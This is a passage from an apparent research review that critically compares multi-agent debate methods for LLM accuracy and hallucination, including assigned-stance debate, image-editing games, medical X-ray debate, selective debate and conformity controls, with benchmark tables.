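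CSMAD's most useful result for hallucination comes from 5,481 product claims that a model had written for Amazon, 1,264 of which human annotators judged false. Company policy prevented Gupta and colleagues from publishing absolute scores, so they report only gains over self-reflection. With Claude, the share of false claims caught rose by 12.7 percentage points under CSMAD and 7.1 under CFMAD, a difference of about 70 claims. CSMAD's precision also improved more, so it did not catch more false claims just by rejecting more claims overall.

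CSMAD also used 29% fewer tokens than CFMAD. It needed about 2,200 per product claim, which was still four times as many as self-reflection.

### Altering the picture one agent sees

For questions about pictures, a designer can create disagreement by editing the picture. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* (Liang, Wei and Zheng, 2026) bases its method on a party game in which players try to identify an "undercover" player.

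Suppose the question is how many clear glasses are on a table, and the picture shows four. A language model chooses a change that would alter the answer, and an image editor turns one of the glasses into a red cup. Software checks that the new picture looks natural and closely resembles the original. One agent, the undercover agent, gets the edited picture, and the others get the original. The agents describe what they see and vote on who has the edited picture, while the undercover agent tries to avoid detection. The agent with the most votes is removed. Once the undercover agent is out, the others work out a final answer together.

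Liang and colleagues describe the undercover agent as the one "suffering from hallucinations", but that agent may be describing its own picture accurately. The designer knows which agent has the edited picture and could remove that agent without a vote. An agent that sees four glasses and reports three would be hallucinating, but it would give the same answer as the undercover agent, and the vote might remove someone else. Winning the game therefore doesn't show that the remaining agents are reliable.

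The game might still help by making agents look more closely at a detail. In one example, a logo reads "Red Deer", but a single model and an ordinary debate both mistake it for the Red Bull logo. In the game, the undercover agent's picture reads "Red Bull". The other agents point out that theirs reads "Red Deer" and reach the right answer.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of general questions about images, MMMU and MMStar, and on two hallucination tests, HallusionBench and POPE. HallusionBench uses misleading images, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that can process images. The HallusionBench score is an average of three accuracy measures, and the others are plain accuracy.

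| Method | MMMU | MMStar | HallusionBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 45.0 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 87.4 |
| Self-reflection | 45.8 | 61.5 | 48.8 | 85.9 |
| Debate decided by vote | 44.7 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 80.0 |
| Debate decided by a judge | 47.4 | 62.3 | 50.2 | 85.2 |
| Undercover Gaming | 50.3 | 63.8 | 53.8 | 88.4 |

The gains were smaller with InternVL3 14B, a larger model. Undercover Gaming beat the judged debate by 1.6 points on HallusionBench and by 0.5 or less on the other three tests. On MMStar, which has 1,500 questions, its lead was 0.2 points, or about three questions. Liang and colleagues report that their improvements are significant at the 1% level, but a lead of three questions in a single run could not be significant at that level.

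On POPE, Qwen was more accurate after the game but hallucinated more objects. Its precision fell from 96.8% to 95.6%, while its recall rose from 77.3% to 80.5%. If half of the 3,000 questions concern objects that are present, which is consistent with the published accuracy, Qwen wrongly reported about 38 absent objects by itself and about 56 after the game, but it also recognized about 48 more present objects. With InternVL3, precision and recall both rose.

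When Liang and colleagues removed the image editing, Qwen's scores fell to 62.3 on MMStar and 50.2 on HallusionBench, the same as for the judged debate. The method's whole advantage over judged debate on those two tests therefore seems to depend on image editing. On MMMU, the version without editing still scored almost two points higher than the judged debate.

More discussion before the vote did not reliably help. On MMMU, Qwen scored 47.9 with no rounds of discussion, 50.3 with one and 48.0 with two. The main results match the one-round setting, so part of the gain may come from choosing the setting that happened to work best on the same questions. The paper doesn't report how much computation the method needs, including for generating the edited pictures, and doesn't compare the method with CFMAD.

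### Searching an X-ray for contrary evidence

In *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), the opponent's objections must refer to something in the image. In the paper's example, the first agent reads a chest X-ray as pneumonia. The opponent writes a "probe", a short description of something that would count against this diagnosis, such as signs that the lung has lost volume. A separate model, adapted to medical images, compares the probe with each small patch of the X-ray and highlights the best matches.

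Here it highlights the left side of the diaphragm, which is higher than normal. The opponent argues that this points to lost volume rather than infected lung tissue. A mediator assesses the objection, and the first agent changes its diagnosis to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The opponent has instructions to disprove whatever diagnosis it receives, but the first agent can defend or revise its diagnosis. The exchange lasts up to three turns.

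Dialectic-Med calculates the strength of an objection from how well the patches match the probe. If patch i has a match score of sᵢ, its weight is

e^(sᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ),

where the sum covers all patches and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the best ones. The strength of the objection is the average weight of the highlighted patches. If it is below 0.3, the debate ends and the current diagnosis stands.

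This formula measures how much better the best patches match the probe than the rest do, not whether the sign is present. Adding the same amount to every match score leaves the weights unchanged. An X-ray on which every patch matches the probe poorly can therefore produce as strong an objection as one with a clear match. The opponent and mediator have to detect when the highlighted area doesn't show what the probe describes.

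Lu and Su tested the method on two sets of questions about X-rays and other scans (VQA-RAD and MIMIC-CXR-VQA) and one about microscope images (PathVQA). With GPT-5.1, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.5% on VQA-RAD, from 68.9% to 72.3% on PathVQA, and from 68.1% to 76.3% on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, at nearly four times the cost of a single chain of thought. They had filtered MIMIC-CXR-VQA, where the gain was largest, to keep complex cases with competing diagnoses, and they don't say how many questions remained.

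They also measured hallucinations directly on MIMIC-CXR-VQA. When GPT-4o worked alone, 12.1% of the findings it mentioned were unsupported, compared with 6.5% with Dialectic-Med. Three radiologists, who did not know which system had written each explanation, rated faithfulness to the image at 3.42 out of 5 for GPT-4o alone and 4.33 for Dialectic-Med.

The ablation shows how much the image search contributed. The full version's scores match GPT-4o's in the main results, so the table also includes GPT-4o's accuracy with a single chain of thought from those results.

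| Version | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Full Dialectic-Med | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| No opponent | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| Image search without the probe | 65.6 | 72.1 |
| Opponent without image search | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Single chain of thought, ablation | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Single chain of thought, main results | 65.0 | 74.3 |

An opponent that argued without the image search lowered accuracy by almost four points compared with no opponent. Lu and Su suggest that such opponents invent plausible objections to things that aren't in the image. Searching the image without a probe for contrary signs didn't help either, so the gain seems to require both a specific question and a way to check it.

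The two figures for a single chain of thought differ by 4.5 points on one test and 7.8 on the other, and Lu and Su do not explain why. Even the opponent without image search improves on a single model if the lower figures are used, but it does worse if the higher ones are used, and the full method's gain on VQA-RAD then shrinks from 11.7 points to 4.0.

Another ablation result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method. Dialectic-Med is supposed to choose the final diagnosis by scoring each path from the first diagnosis through the objections and revisions. But in the published procedure each revision follows from the one before, so there is only one path. Lu and Su nevertheless report that taking the last diagnosis instead lowers performance on MIMIC-CXR-VQA by 3.5 points. The program they ran may therefore differ from the one they describe.

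### New evidence or only an instruction to disagree

All three methods did worse when the challenge added less new material, such as a bare negation, an unedited picture, or an opponent without the image search. This is probably because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake when given the same material. A differently worded claim can lead the model to retrieve other facts, and a highlighted patch can direct attention to something the first agent missed.

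The critic doesn't always need new material, though. CFMAD's critic is only told to disagree, yet the attacks and replies improved the results, most clearly on Hover and CosmosQA, where the prompt included a text the critic could search for a missed detail. Telling the critic to disagree may be enough when it has something reliable to check and can check it well. GPT-4o may have been too poor at reading X-rays to check them without help.

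The errors a debate can fix also depend on the kind of new material it introduces. CSMAD's second claim comes from the same model and adds no facts, so it won't correct something the model has consistently learned wrong. The edited picture in Undercover Gaming is false by design and can only redirect attention to the original. Dialectic-Med adds a second model with medical training, which may find a sign that the first one missed. This could explain its larger gains, but some of the improvement may come from the extra model rather than the debate. Lu and Su didn't test an agent working alone with the same probe and highlighted patches.

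None of the three papers combines new evidence with preset stances. In the X-ray example, one agent could defend pneumonia and another atelectasis, each using the image search to look for signs against the other's diagnosis. Comparing this with a version where each agent chooses its own diagnosis would show whether assigned stances still help once the agents have evidence to check.

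## One debater for and one against: results across text benchmarks

An older design than CFMAD uses only two debaters, one that answers the question and one instructed to disagree. Tian Liang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. In a 2026 benchmark that tested this design on seven sets of text questions, all five models scored lower on average than when they answered once without debate. The losses varied widely by subject, and other experiments suggest that they depend on how firmly the second debater has to disagree.

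### An answer, an opponent and a judge

Tian Liang and colleagues wanted to fix a problem they call "degeneration of thought". They argue that once a model is confident in an answer, self-reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They ran five rounds of self-reflection or debate, marked by hand whether each round contradicted the one before, and found that rounds of self-reflection seldom did.

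In this design, the affirmative debater answers the question and gives its reasons. The negative debater's prompt states that it disagrees with those points and asks for its own reasons and answer. The judge then decides whether the round has produced a correct solution. If not, the debaters continue for up to three rounds, after which the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

In one example, the debaters must find Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3 metres per second. The affirmative debater takes the midpoint, 2 metres per second. Its opponent objects that nobody can work out the average without knowing the distance. The objection is false, but it shifts the debate to distance and time. If the slope is d metres long, Alice walks 2d metres in d + d/3 seconds, so the distance cancels and her average speed is 1.5 metres per second,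 which is the answer the judge chooses.

CFMAD assigns a defender and a critic to each candidate answer. Here the debate starts from one answer that the model generated normally, and the only assigned stance is that this answer is wrong. In the earlier question about the hottest surface, if the model answered "Mercury", the opponent could propose Venus, but it could also propose the Moon, and no critic would be assigned to attack that answer. If the model answered "Venus", the opponent would have to argue against the right answer.

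Tian Liang and colleagues tested the design on 200 trick questions like the one about Alice. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right when it answered directly, 28.0% with chain of thought, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. Debate got 15 more questions right than voting, a difference of slightly more than two standard errors by Wang's rule for paired comparisons. Debate generated about two and a half times as many tokens as chain of thought.

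These questions suit the design unusually well because the obvious answer is nearly always wrong. GPT-3.5's first answer is wrong about three-quarters of the time, so an opponent that always rejects it will usually be right. A judge that favours the opponent will also do well, and this one did. On 200 translations, GPT-3.5 as judge chose the opponent's (negative) side 104 times and the affirmative side 87 times. With GPT-4 in every role, the split was 124 to 67.

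On an ordinary test, the first answer is more often right. Suppose it is right with probability p, and the debate corrects a share r of wrong answers and overturns a share h of right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − ph,

which is positive only if r/h is greater than p/(1 − p). When p is 0.26, a debate can overturn right answers at almost three times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones and still break even. When p is 0.8, it has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

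The design can meet that higher standard. In the same paper, debate raised GPT-3.5's score from 70.2 to 73.8 on grade-school mathematics and from 87.3 to 92.1 on simpler addition and subtraction problems. A judge can check these answers by redoing the calculation.

### M3MAD-Bench

*M3MAD-Bench* (Ao Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debate methods under the same conditions, using 500 questions sampled from each of seven text datasets. These were MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, the mathematics sets MATH and GSM-Hard, the medical exams MedMCQA and MedQA, and the science test GPQA. The majority vote used five answers. Collaborative debate followed Du and colleagues' method, with three copies of the model debating for two rounds. In DMAD, a second collaborative method, one copy used chain of thought, another started from a general principle and a third wrote a program. The table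 gives each model's average score.

| Model | Direct answer | Majority vote | Collaborative debate | DMAD | For-and-against debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 60.1 |

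For-and-against debate scored lowest with every model. Its reported average for GPT-4o mini seems to be wrong, since the seven published scores average 61.1, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking. With about 3,500 questions per model, Wang's rule gives a margin of roughly 1.6 points. Debate scored below direct answering by clearly more than that margin with four models, and by slightly more with Qwen2.5 14B.

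Ao Li and colleagues conclude that collaborative debate consistently outperforms adversarial debate. This matches the ranking, but DMAD, which is also collaborative, scored below direct answering with all five models. The collaborative method that improved on direct answering beat a majority vote by at most 1.3 points and lost to it once, so discussion added little over asking several times and taking a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, cites other recent work in which plain debate often did worse than a majority vote and used more computation.

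The benchmark included only one method that assigns debaters opposing stances. It did not include CFMAD, and all five models were small or inexpensive ones from before 2026. Mixing models did not fix the method's weak results either. On three of the text datasets, debates between different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 62.4, while debates between copies of one model ranged from 45.9 to 66.2 depending on the model.

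The researchers also read 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions, and in 17, a right answer came up but the final step failed to select it. The researchers do not separate these failures by method, so we can't tell from the counts whether opposition caused more of them than agreement did. Some of the final answers would probably have been wrong even without a debate.

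Both kinds of debate used far more tokens and took longer than a single answer. As with CFMAD, much of the increase came from prompts that included earlier replies.

### Where the losses came from

The effect of for-and-against debate varies widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each model's change in score compared with direct answering, averaged over the two datasets in each subject.

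| Model | Mathematics | Medicine | MMLU and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.3 | −15.1 | −16.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | +2.8 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −31.9 | −7.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | −4.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.6 | −9.6 | −3.6 |

Qwen2.5 7B's drop in mathematics looks more like a technical failure than a series of lost arguments. Its score fell from 75.0 to 40.6 on MATH and from 53.6 to 24.2 on GSM-Hard, but by only one point on MMLU. The 14-billion-parameter version did not score lower in mathematics, and InternLM3, a model of similar size to the 7B, improved. The judge only has to name an option on a multiple-choice test, but it has to write out the result in mathematics. If a small model acting as judge gives no number, or gives one in a form the scoring program can't read, it gets no credit even if the debaters found the answer.

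Ao Li and colleagues do not report how many debates ended without a usable answer, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It also can't account for all of the losses. The two mathematics sets contribute about 9 points of Qwen2.5 7B's 12.9-point average loss, but the model still lost an average of about 5 points on the other five datasets. Llama did badly in every subject, but it also lost 8.4 points with DMAD, where no agent is told to disagree, so it may have had trouble with complicated instructions of any kind.

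The losses in medicine are harder to dismiss. Every model lost accuracy, the questions are multiple choice, and GPT-4o mini lost almost 10 points, compared with less than 2 in mathematics. On MedQA, its accuracy fell from 79.2% alone to 70.6% after debate, so the debates must have overturned at least 11% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones.

A likely reason is that a judge can check a calculation from the transcript but has to recall a medical fact. An opponent told to reject the right diagnosis can write a plausible case for another one, and a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge has no way to check it. Lu and Su found a similar effect with X-rays, where an opponent that couldn't search the image made the results worse than having no opponent.

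### How firmly the opponent should disagree

Ao Li and colleagues used the published version of the design, in which the opponent must refute the first answer and supply another. Tian Liang and colleagues had already compared four prompts, ranging from full consensus to disagreement on every point. The last of these produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, but a milder prompt gave better translations.

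The effect was larger on medical questions. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) tested the for-and-against design, under the name Multi-Persona, on 376 questions from MedQA. Prompts that set how much the debaters should agree improved its accuracy by about 15%, compared with about 5% for collaborative debate. The setting chosen for the full dataset was 90% agreement. A debater that agrees 90% of the time mostly leaves the first answer unchanged, so much of this gain may come from overturning fewer correct answers.

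Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, tested a later version of the design on MedQA with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy rose from 76.6% with a single chain-of-thought answer to 81.9% with debate. Their prompt tells the opponent to disagree "when warranted" and lets it agree explicitly. Their program also rejects any verdict that breaks the required format and asks the judge again. Without these changes, GPT-4o mini had lost 8.6 points on the same dataset. The models also differ, so the comparison can't show which change mattered, but it suggests that the M3MAD-Bench result may be specific to the instructions used.

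Few researchers have tested debate settings systematically. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that the field had settled on a narrow set of designs by convention. A fair test of assigned opposition would keep the model and answer format fixed and change only the opponent's instructions.

### Debating only the doubtful answers

Even when debate raises average accuracy, it doesn't help on most questions. In Fan and colleagues' MedQA experiment, debate corrected 11.9% of all answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. Another 70.0% were right both times and 11.5% were wrong both times. Some of the changes would have happened if the model had answered again without debate. But a system that could identify the 11.9% in advance and debate only those questions would gain more than twice as much with about an eighth of the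 debates.

iMAD, which Fan and colleagues posted in November 2025, tries to do this from a single reply. The prompt tells the model to answer with step-by-step reasoning, then to argue against its own answer, and finally to choose an answer and state its confidence in both sides. The forced counterargument is a small assigned-stance debate inside one response.

A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the reply. They include the question's length and type, the stated confidence, sentence complexity, and how often the model uses hedges such as "maybe", words of certainty such as "definitely", and contrasts such as "however". Stated confidence alone is a poor guide because wrong answers often come with high confidence. Hedging in the counterargument was among the more influential features.

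A small neural network turns the features into a score p between 0 and 1, and the system holds a debate if p is below 0.7. In training, the main penalty for each answer is

- −(1 − p)² ln p if the answer is right,
- −2p² ln(1 − p) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 3.7, twice that for a right answer with a score of 0.1. This makes the network less likely to accept wrong answers. Two more terms penalize scores that don't match signs of hesitation in the reply or the actual share of right answers.

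iMAD's training labels record only whether the model's answer was right, not whether a debate corrected it. Fan and colleagues tried labeling successful corrections directly, but these made up only 6–9% of cases, and the same response could be corrected in one debate and not in the next. iMAD therefore looks for answers the model seems unsure of, on the theory that debate can change these but not confident errors.

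The network was trained on a set of medical questions and a set of questions about images, neither of which was used in the evaluation. The table shows accuracy on the three text datasets, with tokens per question in brackets.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.6 (653) | 86.8 (764) | 71.3 (618) |
| Majority vote of five | 77.3 (3,482) | 88.2 (3,772) | 74.5 (3,622) |
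| Debate on every question | 81.9 (4,034) | 89.5 (3,348) | 76.4 (3,446) |
| iMAD | 82.0 (1,300) | 89.2 (1,010) | 84.8 (1,025) |

On MedQA, iMAD held a debate on 13.5% of the questions. Debate would correct a wrong answer on 11.9% of all questions and spoil a right one on 6.6%. The debated questions included 7.1 of those 11.9 percentage points and only 1.7 of the 6.6. iMAD matched the accuracy of debating every question with 68% fewer tokens. Across all six datasets, three of which involve images, it used 57% to 70% fewer tokens. The 92% reduction that the paper highlights comes from a comparison with a method that uses more tokens because it divides five agents into groups.

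The 13.5-point gain over chain of thought on GSM8K deserves less weight. Gemini 2.0 Flash's starting score was 71.3 and GPT-5 nano scored only 70.4 in the same paper, while Fang and colleagues measured 75.7 for the much older GPT-3.5. Something in the set-up, perhaps the limit of 512 tokens per reply, may have lowered the single models' scores, and a debate could then recover those points.

The results on other models make it less clear what produced the gains. With Qwen 3.0 on MMLU, chain of thought used 1,131 tokens per question, iMAD used 1,523, and debating every question used 149,686. iMAD's extra 392 tokens per question are enough for average-length debates on about 0.3% of questions, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.3 points, but accuracy rose by 3.9 points. Unless the selected debates were very short or the token counts are wrong, most of that improvement must have come from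 the self-critique prompt. With Gemini, however, essentially the whole gain came from the debates, according to the published breakdown. Reporting the accuracy of the self-critique reply alone would show how much of the gain came from the prompt and how much from the debates.

Selecting questions for debate by hesitation also tends to miss confident errors. On MMLU, iMAD skipped debates that would have corrected 3.5% of the answers, slightly more than the 3.4% it did correct. Fan and colleagues attribute this to short factual questions, on which wrong answers often sound fluent and sure. Users are least likely to notice these errors.

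## How many changed answers are due to the debate

Some of the answers that changed in Fan and colleagues' MedQA debates might have changed without the debate, because models often change an answer when someone asks them to reconsider it. To measure the effect of the other debaters' replies, an experimenter has to ask the model again without showing it those replies, and compare the results.

Most studies of debate leave out this control. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared majority votes before and after collaborative debate, using ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, every group did worse after debating. The loss ranged from 0.8 points for three copies of GPT-4o mini, which is well within the margin of error, to 8.0 points for a mixed group of the two weaker models. Seven groups did worse on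 MMLU, and four did worse on grade-school mathematics. These figures can't show whether the other models' arguments caused the losses, since Huang and colleagues had found that models sometimes do worse after just reviewing their own work.

### Asking again with no peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those lacked later records, leaving 1,040 disputed questions and 5,200 individual answers.

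Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer. In the control, it saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In the second, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third, their reasoning as well. The table gives percentages of the 5,200 answers.

| What the copy saw | Changed its answer | Correct afterwards |
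|---|---|---|
| Its own answer only | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| The others' answers too | 46.9 | 44.5 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 |

Before any review, 36.9% of these answers were correct. More than a third of answers changed with no peer present, and those changes alone produced over half of the improvement that followed full debate.

The peers probably caused between a fifth and two-fifths of the changed answers. Seeing the others' answers raised the share of changed answers by 9.9 points, which is 21% of all the changes in that condition. This estimate may be too low, because peers can also stop a copy from making a change it would otherwise have made. Following individual answers gives a higher estimate. Of the 2,436 that changed, 960 (39%) came from copies that had kept their answer in the control and then switched to one that a peer had given. This may be too high, because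 a copy whose answer varies can happen to repeat it the one time it is asked alone.

The next table shows whether the changes helped by dividing them into corrections, new errors and moves from one wrong answer to another.

| Source of the change | Corrections | New errors | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
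| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The second and third rows contain only copies that had kept their answer in the control. The third row has slightly more new errors than corrections, though the difference could be chance. Overall accuracy still rose when copies could read the reasoning, so most of the gain must have come from copies whose answers had already changed in one of the other conditions.

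The improvement disappeared in the final vote. The next table gives majority-vote accuracy and cost over all 4,900 questions, with second answers only on the disputed ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 75.13 | 700 |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Vote after asking again alone | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing the others' answers | 77.18 | 4,522 |
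| Vote after full debate | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Debate used 57% more tokens than asking again and reached the same accuracy. Each method got 107 group answers right that the other got wrong. The 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is ±0.59 percentage points, so debate can't have had a large advantage on this test. Individual accuracy can rise without improving group accuracy, because the result of the vote doesn't change when a fourth copy switches to the correct answer that three others already gave.

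The size of the control effect depends on the prompt's wording. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider", but only 8.8% when asked to answer again. When it answered without seeing its earlier answer, the two answers disagreed 22.4% of the time. This higher rate fits the finding from the latitude experiment that models tend to keep an answer they can see.

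Models also differ in how often they change their answers without a debate. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. The number of answers changed after a debate is therefore weak evidence of the debate's effect unless the study includes a control for the same model.

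### When a peer has the right answer

The other models in a debate can correct a mistake only if at least one of them has the right answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 1,811 answers were wrong at first and stayed wrong when GPT-4o reconsidered them alone. None of the other four copies of the model had the right answer in 49% of these cases, and most of them had it in only 11%.

When a right answer was available, GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to switch to it than to switch away from one. Hao and colleagues found that copies of the model changed 33% of their wrong answers to right ones and 24% of their right answers to wrong ones, after adjusting for how many peers shared each copy's first answer.

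They then took 250 wrong answers that GPT-4o had kept when reconsidering alone and, for each one, showed it four peer answers, controlling how many were right. GPT-4o ended up correct 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The largest increase came when right and wrong peer answers became equal in number, so GPT-4o was responding strongly to how many peers gave each answer.

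An assigned-stance debate with one defender per answer gives each answer equal support at the start. This keeps a right answer from being outnumbered when few copies of the model would have chosen it. But it also discards the information in an ordinary vote, where the answer most copies give is usually more likely to be right.

Hao and colleagues also measured how often false arguments, like those that assigned stances produce, persuade a model. In 500 cases, they told a model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

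| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text with no real argument | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible false argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues drew the cases from questions on which reading peers' reasoning had already led GPT-4o to a wrong answer. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o's real first answer was the one the peer defended. Comparing the rows is more useful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to accept generic text than a bare answer, which suggests that it detected the lack of an argument, but a specific false argument still nearly doubled its adoption rate. The arguments also differed in length, so content may not explain the whole effect.

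### Relevant and unrelated arguments

Asking a model the same question again without a debate removes the peers' arguments, but it also makes the prompt much shorter. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) therefore compared debate with two controls. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the first control, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the second, added to address the difference in prompt length, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems.

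The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger ones, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Test and model | One copy, first answer | Debate | Unrelated arguments | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
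| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's score on GSM-Hard more than doubles between the first two columns, but the gain shouldn't be credited to debate itself. Copies that reviewed their own answers alone did slightly better, and so did copies that read arguments about other problems. Debate scored below solitary review in all six rows and below unrelated arguments in five. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as solitary review.

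In this control, relevant arguments gave these models no advantage over unrelated ones. Relevant arguments could still have some value, because the unrelated ones were coherent solutions and the copies may have picked up a useful method or format from them.

Part of the gain from any kind of review probably came from extra space to reason. The first prompt told each copy to be concise and use at most four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single copy of Qwen more space and told it to check its work, its score on MMLU-Hard rose to 66.7, the same as for ten copies reviewing alone. The single copy used 619 tokens per question, while the debate used 17,401. But one copy with more space didn't always do as well as several copies. On GSM-Hard, the single copy of Qwen reached only 43.5, and Ministral's score fell to 18.7.

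On GSM-Hard, a copy of Ministral that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' work. Solitary review succeeded where debate failed in 100 attempts, and in 56 of them most of the copies had been right before the debate began.

Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90% of Qwen's copies gave the same answer after debate, compared with 82% after solitary review, but debate was less accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also point out that when the group chose a wrong answer, at least one copy often had the right one. This happened even more often after solitary review, so it doesn't show that debate in particular discards right answers. With ten copies and four options, a copy may also be right by luck.

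The results on MMLU-Hard are less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because each run used the same 100 questions. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the Qwen experiment with more randomness in the model's word choice, solitary review fell to 60.0 and debate scored 61.7. The GSM-Hard result with Qwen is more certain because it used 1,017 questions.

Neither study compared methods at equal token budgets. One full debate in Hao and colleagues' study used 7,019 tokens, enough to collect ten separate answers from GPT-4o and take a vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites an equal-budget comparison by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in which self-consistency did best at some budgets and debate or another way of combining answers did best at others. Debate might therefore be worth using at one budget even if it does worse than a low-token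 control at another.

### Telling models not to conform

If models give in to their peers too easily, one possible remedy is to tell them not to. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) told debaters that some of the others might be adversaries. Each debater had to look for flaws in the others' reasoning and change its own answer only if there was a clear sign that it was wrong.

FREE-MAD also replaces the majority vote with a score for each answer that appears during the debate. A debater's first answer earns 20 points. An answer then gains points when a debater keeps or adopts it and loses points when a debater abandons it. Later rounds count for less because debaters have read more of one another's work and may be conforming. An answer can therefore win even if few debaters hold it at the end.

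Cui and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table gives overall accuracy after one round of debate.

| Debate prompt | Majority vote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1 | 61.4 |
| Against conformity | 55.7 | 64.4 |

Telling debaters to resist the majority added 1.7 points with a majority vote and 3.0 with the score, while the score added 7 to 9 points whichever prompt the debaters received. On tests of logic and specialist knowledge, debaters did better without the instruction. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model lacking the relevant knowledge changes its answer more or less at random when given this instruction.

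The score is based on the assumption that a new answer is more likely to be right than the one it replaces. The figures from Hao and colleagues support this only weakly. Among copies that adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, the new answer was right 36% of the time and the old one 31%. The assumption may hold better in Cui and colleagues' groups, which combined the old and weak Qwen1.5 7B with a much stronger model. A change there may often mean the weak model has adopted the strong one's answer. Cui and colleagues did not run a control in which the models reconsidered alone.

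Hao and colleagues tried a similar instruction on the 20% of GPT-4o's answers that seemed most likely to switch. New errors fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they applied it only to answers they knew were right, accuracy rose by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. But any prompt that discourages changes will help if every first answer is right, and in real use, no one knows beforehand which ones are.

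Wynn and colleagues instead told models to maximize a payoff given only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the models abandoned. All these prompts change how readily a model changes its answer without indicating which answer is right. The same is true of CFMAD's instruction to defend an answer, which strengthens right and wrong answers alike.

### Opposition among newer models

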